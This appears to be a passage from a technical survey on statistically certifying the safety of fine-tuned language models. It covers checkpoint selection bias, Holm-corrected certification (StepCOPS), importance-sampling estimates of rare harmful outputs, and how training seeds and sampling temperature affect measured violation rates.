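One would expect this if the extra margin in training helps, since Safe RLHF trains to the limit itself and a small error can make the policy violate it. The paper acknowledges that one run per limit is too few to estimate a failure rate.

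The guarantee covers only the score from the learned cost model, which also guided the training. It assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. According to the paper, this assumption can fail when users rephrase requests or are adversarial.

HC-RLHF's limit of zero also has no definite meaning, because its cost model is trained only on comparisons, without the sign terms that set the zero point. The paper still counts responses with costs above zero as harmful. Training the cost model with the sign terms would solve this. Alternatively, the tester could apply the same bound to the candidate's improvement over the reference policy, which doesn't depend on the zero point.

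### Choosing among checkpoints

Training usually produces several versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and a developer has to pick one. C-DPO chose from 15 checkpoints, keeping the one with the highest reward among those that appeared to meet the limit, based on four responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

Suppose five of the checkpoints have a true mean cost of +0.3, slightly over the limit, and their costs vary as much as the final policy's. If the 4,000 responses are independent, each checkpoint has a 13% chance of appearing to meet the limit, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 50%. If the four responses to a prompt always have the same cost, these chances rise to 28% and 81%.

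Ranking by reward makes this worse. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict on dangerous prompts, so the highest-reward checkpoint among those that appear to pass is likely to be close to the limit, where a small error in the cost estimate changes whether it passes. Testing more responses per checkpoint reduces the error, but selection still favors checkpoints whose cost was underestimated.

Liu and colleagues kept this bias out of their final figures by testing on new prompts. A bound from such a test is as valid as if there had been only one policy. This no longer holds if the first choice fails and the developer tests the second choice on the same prompts, because the test set is then being used to select the policy.

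Another solution is to calculate a stricter bound for every checkpoint. The Bonferroni correction divides the error probability by the number of checkpoints. With 15 checkpoints and an overall error probability of 5%, each one gets 0.33%, and the multiplier in the bound rises from 1.645 to about 2.71. If C-DPO's responses are independent, the bound on its mean would move from −0.31 to −0.13, and C-DPO would still pass.

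### StepCOPS

Shihab and colleagues designed StepCOPS to choose one policy from a fixed set and certify it. They tested it on 24 candidates, combining six publicly available language models with two system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and two text-generation settings. None of the candidates came from constrained offline training, but the method only requires that they be fixed before the test.

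The three-judge jury scores every response. The aim is to certify a floor for each policy, which is a score that at most 10% of its responses fall below.

- Every candidate answers 4,000 prompts, and StepCOPS proposes the score at its 7.5th percentile as the floor. Aiming for 7.5% instead of 10% leaves some room for sampling error.
- Every candidate answers 2,500 new prompts, and StepCOPS counts the scores below the proposed floor. If the floor were too high, at least 250 would be expected on average. The p-value is the chance of a count as low as the observed one when the true share is exactly 10%.
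- Holm's procedure sorts the 24 p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with $0.05/24$, the next with $0.05/23$, and so on, certifying floors until the first comparison fails.
- StepCOPS selects the candidate with the highest certified floor. It abstains if it certified no floors, or if the highest is below a minimum set in advance.

The certificate is valid because the proposed floors are fixed before the second sample arrives. Holm's procedure corrects for testing multiple candidates. Suppose that $m$ of the proposed floors are too high. By the time the procedure reaches the first of these, it has certified at most $24-m$ others, so it can certify that floor only if its p-value is at most $0.05/m$. The chance that any of the $m$ p-values is that small is at most $m \times 0.05/m$, or 5%. This bound holds even though all the candidates answer the same prompts and their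 scores are related.

In one example from the paper, the candidate with the best proposed floor, 62.4, had 209 of its 2,500 scores below that floor. Its p-value of 0.0029 was the tenth smallest. This was above the Bonferroni threshold of $0.05/24 \approx 0.0021$, so the floor would not have been certified under Bonferroni. It was below the Holm threshold of $0.05/15 \approx 0.0033$, so the floor was certified under Holm, which changed the selected policy.

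Shihab and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 500 times and checked the floors against a separate sample of 30,000 prompts. The selected policy's floor was valid in 96.4% of trials, which is consistent with the 95% guarantee. StepCOPS abstained in 2.4% of trials and certified an average of 10.8 candidates, compared with 7.4 for Bonferroni.

In the same experiments, a simpler method overstated the floor on average. It picked the candidate with the highest measured 10th percentile and reported that percentile as the floor. The reported floors averaged 62.6, while the true 10th percentiles of the selected policies averaged 60.7. Choosing by average score was worse for the lower tail, because the candidate with the best average (82.4) had a 10th percentile of 49.6, which ranked 18th of the 24.

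Changing the size of the second sample had little effect on validity but a large effect on how useful the result was:

| New prompts for certification | Floor valid | Average certified floor | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.2% | 55.1 | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 58.8 | 8.6% |
| 2,500 | 96.4% | 62.4 | 2.4% |
| 5,000 | 95.8% | 63.6 | 1.0% |

The main setting is fairly expensive. The 24 candidates each answer 6,500 prompts, which makes 156,000 responses and 468,000 judge ratings per selection.

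The certificate applies only to the jury's score, and Shihab and colleagues say it does not cover human safety. It also doesn't limit how bad the lowest 10% of responses can be. A developer with a limit on the violation rate could use the same tests more directly by counting flagged responses instead of scores below a floor. With 2,500 responses and a 5% limit, a single policy could have up to about 106 flagged responses and pass at 95% confidence. The strictest comparison for 24 checkpoints would allow about 94, so testing them all at once only slightly lowers the highest measured violation rate that passes, from about 4.2% to 3.8%.

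### Estimating very rare failures

A violation rate low enough to pass a test can still produce many harmful answers once the model is deployed. At a million requests a day, a rate of one in a million means about one harmful answer a day. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million ordinary sampled responses without a violation.

Ordinary tests also miss failures that are rare on each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They used a model trained to judge harm to compare one greedy answer per request with 10,000 sampled answers.

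| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The larger samples indicate that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B are not equally safe, and that at least one of them has harmful answers to more than a few of the requests. The greedy answers suggest the opposite on both points. However, the last column is very sensitive to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The large differences between models suggest that false alarms don't account for all the flagged answers, but people would need to read those answers to find out how many are false alarms.

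Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, calculated from the average difference between unsafe and safe examples. This version gives harmful answers much more often. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated chance that the original model answers harmfully is

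$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(x,y_i).$$

As when reweighting stored responses, the ratio has one factor per token, which can make the estimate unreliable for long answers. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by using the unsafe version to generate only the beginning of an answer and the original model to generate the rest, so the remaining factors are all 1. This works well when the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

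With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. Across the benchmarks, the method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A developer could use the method on an offline-trained policy, since it needs only the weights, a judge and some examples for building the unsafe version. Averaging the estimates over a random set of test prompts would give the overall violation rate.

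The method can still miss harms that the unsafe version rarely produces. If altering that version's activations makes it help with crimes but leaves it just as careful about medical advice, the sample will contain few dangerous medical answers and the estimate may be too low. The 10,000 ordinary samples used for comparison are also too few to check estimates much below one in 10,000.

Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so one prompt's estimate is a poor guide to the risk on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict average and worst-case risk on new prompts from the estimates for many tested ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives every query a continuous risk score, even if its answer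 was harmless, and projects how these scores grow as the number of queries increases from a small test to the scale of deployment. Both approaches need test prompts that resemble the ones users will send.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method, GA-AMLS, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, estimates the probability of each step separately, and multiplies the results. For example, if an event requires passing six thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the event's probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. So far the method has been used only on transformers with one to four layers, to estimate how often a particular token is the model's top choice. That event is much simpler than a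 model writing a harmful paragraph.

Their comparison of methods is still relevant to safety tests. Some methods that search for inputs leading to the rare event often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. GA-AMLS often did better than the strongest competing method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The competing method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A test used to decide whether to release a policy should usually favor overestimates, since the worst error is accepting an unsafe policy.

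If a tester samples 3,000 independent responses and finds no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%, whatever kinds of harm the policy is prone to. An estimate of zero from importance sampling doesn't support such a bound, because the sampling may have targeted the wrong kind of harm. Ordinary sampling is therefore the better basis for passing a policy. The faster methods are most useful for finding prompts on which a policy that has passed still sometimes fails.

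## Would the same training with another random seed pass?

Thousands of responses from one trained model can show that this checkpoint meets the limit, but because they all come from a single training run, they can't show that the training method reliably produces checkpoints that do. A developer about to release a particular checkpoint only needs to know whether that checkpoint meets the limit. Anyone who picks a method from a paper, or who retrains a model every few months, also needs to know whether the method is reliable.

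The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. It can also change the preference labels that Huang and colleagues draw at random for MoCAN. If the combined scores of two responses differ by one point, two seeds will give that pair opposite labels 39% of the time. In C-DPO, the prompts used to estimate the cost are chosen at random, and this choice affects the safety weight $\lambda$ and therefore the later training.

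### Separating the sources of variation

Suppose a test scores $k$ responses to each of $n$ prompts. If a developer repeated the whole process, training included, the measured mean cost would vary from one repetition to the next with a variance of roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{nk}.$$

The three standard deviations measure how much the true mean cost varies between training runs, how much a policy's average cost varies between prompts, and how much the cost varies between responses to the same prompt. Extra responses shrink only the last term and extra prompts shrink the last two, but neither affects the first.

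C-DPO's 10,000 test responses give a standard error of about 0.17 points if they are independent. If training runs differed by a standard deviation of 1 point, the total uncertainty about another run's score would be 1.01 points. A million responses would reduce that uncertainty only to 1.00.

Each source of variation needs its own kind of repetition:

| Source | What to repeat | What to keep the same |
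|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The training | Data, starting model, test prompts |
| Choice of prompts | The draw of test prompts | Trained policy |
| Sampling | The generation of answers | Policy and prompts |
| Evaluator | The scoring | Answers |

Retrained policies also write new answers, so the differences between runs include some sampling noise. In a small test, this noise can hide the differences caused by training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), a paper on protecting safety training from harmful fine-tuning, reports two independent runs of one configuration. The runs had harm scores of 24 and 32 before the attack, and refusal rates of 20% and 40% after it. But the test had only ten prompts, so the refusal rates differed by just two responses. Either training or sampling could have caused that difference.

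### What the published comparisons repeated

Liu and colleagues set the seed to 42 for all of C-DPO's training and testing. This helps others reproduce the run, and 42 is so common that there is little reason to suspect they picked it for its results. But results from one seed don't show whether the same training with another seed would pass.

Huang and colleagues trained one MoCAN model for each required safety gain, and their confidence intervals cover only the sampling of each model's responses, not variation between training runs. The eight models give a hint about that variation. After allowing for a slight trend, the differences between measured and required gains have a standard deviation of about 0.19 points, and sampling alone would produce about 0.14. Variation between runs therefore looks small, although this comparison would miss part of it if all eight models shared a seed.

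Wachi and colleagues also tested SACPO with a second preference dataset and two other base models, Llama 2 and Pythia. Wei and colleagues trained PD-DPO on several base models. These tests are better evidence of how widely a method works than a run with a new seed would be, but they don't measure the effect of the seed, because the base model or the data changed too.

In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues used the single public checkpoint of each of SACPO and P-SACPO. For SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, an appendix reports the mean cost over three training seeds. The test of HC-RLHF was larger, with thirty repeated trainings, but that method trains online.

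### Three seeds of SafeDPO and Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues give the average cost over the three runs and its standard error, using the unified cost model. Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt 3$ recovers the standard deviation between runs. An interval for the average over many runs is then

$$\bar c \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R},$$

where $R$ is the number of runs. Three runs give only a rough idea of the standard deviation $s$, so the 95% multiplier $t$ is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96.

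The question in this section's heading is about one more run. That run could land above or below the average, so its interval has to include its own variation as well as the uncertainty in the average:

$$\bar c \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{R}}.$$

With three runs, this prediction interval is exactly twice as wide as the first interval. More runs would shrink the first interval towards a point, but the prediction interval would never become narrower than the real spread between runs.

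| | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost over three runs | −6.23 | −2.66 |
| Standard error | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| 95% interval for the long-run average | −6.79 to −5.67 | −5.38 to +0.06 |
| 95% interval for the next run | −7.35 to −5.10 | −8.10 to +2.78 |

Another SafeDPO run would very probably meet a mean limit of zero. For Safe RLHF, the intervals for the long-run average and for the next run both include the limit, the first one barely. A test that needs only an upper bound uses a smaller multiplier, 2.92. With it, Safe RLHF's long-run average passes, with a bound of −0.82, but its next run doesn't, with a bound of +1.03.

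All three Safe RLHF runs met the limit. With only three runs, no run's mean cost can be further from the average than twice the standard error, so the worst run had a mean cost of at most −1.40. The interval is wide because there were so few runs. If mean costs are normally distributed across runs, the next Safe RLHF run has about an 8.5% chance of having a mean cost above zero. Without that assumption the evidence is much weaker, since three passes out of three show only that more than 37% of runs would pass (at 95% confidence).

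Across three runs each, Safe RLHF's costs varied almost five times as much as SafeDPO's. This fits reinforcement learning's reputation for instability, but two equally variable methods would show a ratio this large about 8% of the time with that many runs.

Some of SafeDPO's variation between seeds could be sampling noise. Kim and colleagues report two mean costs for their main SafeDPO model, −5.97 and −5.92. The gap is much smaller than the standard deviation across seeds, which suggests that training accounts for most of the variation, though one pair of tests is weak evidence. The appendix gives no violation rates for the three runs, so it doesn't show whether each would meet a 5% limit.

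SACPO's public checkpoint had a mean cost of −4.34, which is 1.63 points above SafeDPO's. If SACPO's runs vary as little as SafeDPO's, the gap is about five standard deviations of the difference between two runs, and the seed can't explain it. If they vary as much as Safe RLHF's, the gap is only 1.5 standard deviations, and the seed could explain it. The smaller variation is more likely because SACPO, like SafeDPO, trains offline. A few more SACPO runs would show how much they vary.

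C-DPO is the hardest case because its mean cost was only −0.58. If new runs were centred on that value, about 3% would exceed the limit with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and about 35% would with 1.5 points. (These are roughly SafeDPO's and Safe RLHF's standard deviations, converted to the v1.0 scale.) C-DPO's adjustment of $\lambda$ should reduce the variation by pulling every run back towards the limit. It also leaves little margin below the limit, because the algorithm lowers $\lambda$ whenever the cost is safely below it.

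### Seed effects in other fine-tuning studies

Studies of other kinds of fine-tuning have found seed effects ranging from under one percentage point to nine. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instruction data with the safety questions removed. They used five seeds per setting and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of them, depending on the seed. This training weakened existing safeguards, so the seed may matter more or less in training meant to strengthen them.

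*Safety for Whom?* (2026) is closer to the constrained case, because its training is meant to control what a model refuses. It compares seeds 42 and 123 for three recipes on Qwen3-8B, over up to 12 passes through the data. Across about 35 comparisons for each measure, the unsafe rate on harmful prompts differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, and over-refusal on XSTest by at most 8.0 points. A 2.3-point increase would take SafeDPO's violation rate from 3.1% to 5.4%. SafeDPO's 12.4% over-refusal rate, measured on one checkpoint, could be even less stable.

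Seeds mattered much less in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter model with DPO on general preference data. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by an average of 32.2 points over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Another version, whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining included safety-related text, behaved almost identically before DPO, but its refusal rate then fell by only 24.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

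The starting model can matter more than the seed, even when tests before DPO show almost no difference between starting models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates among 150 small DPO-trained models to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular base model and 19% to the post-training seed. A developer who applies a published recipe to a different base model should expect more variation than the published seeds show.

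### Sampling seed and temperature

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a finished policy changes its response to the same prompt. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The second column below shows how often the five labels for a prompt were not all the same. The third column, which uses a different judge, shows how often the label of one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of the five.

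| Temperature | Prompts whose label changed, average of four models | Single response matches the majority, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 7.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 90.3% |

Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 responses to a prompt, the label changed for an average of 24.9% of prompts. This average fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as unsafe and to 11.4% when he counted it as safe.

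A violation rate varies less between tests than the individual labels do, because the label changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a fifth of 800 prompts each have a 50% chance of an unsafe answer and the rest always get the same label. With one response per prompt, the violation rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between tests.

Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at high temperatures. This is sensible for deciding which prompts a model usually refuses, but a majority vote is the wrong way to check a limit on violations. A prompt that gets one unsafe answer in five would pass a majority vote, although it counts as a fifth of a violation in the average. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully, and a user who can resend a request may eventually get that response.

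Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the variation. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen suggests the likely cause is small differences in how graphics processors round and batch calculations. The judge also gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen's five answers were identical.

A higher temperature has no consistent effect on average harm. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while temperature made no clear difference for Mistral. In Larsen's data, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0, possibly because some answers were less coherent. A tester therefore can't pick one temperature as the worst case and assume that the others are safer.

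Testing at the deployed temperature is enough only if users can't change it. If they can, Fraser and colleagues recommend testing all the settings available to them, and a policy should pass at each one. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so C-DPO's narrow pass applies to that setting, and C-DPO might fail at another.

Greedy decoding is still useful for comparing training seeds, because it removes most of the sampling noise and leaves mainly the differences caused by training. But it can't replace a test at the users' decoding settings, since it can miss many of the harmful answers that sampling finds, as it did in the tests by Angell and colleagues.
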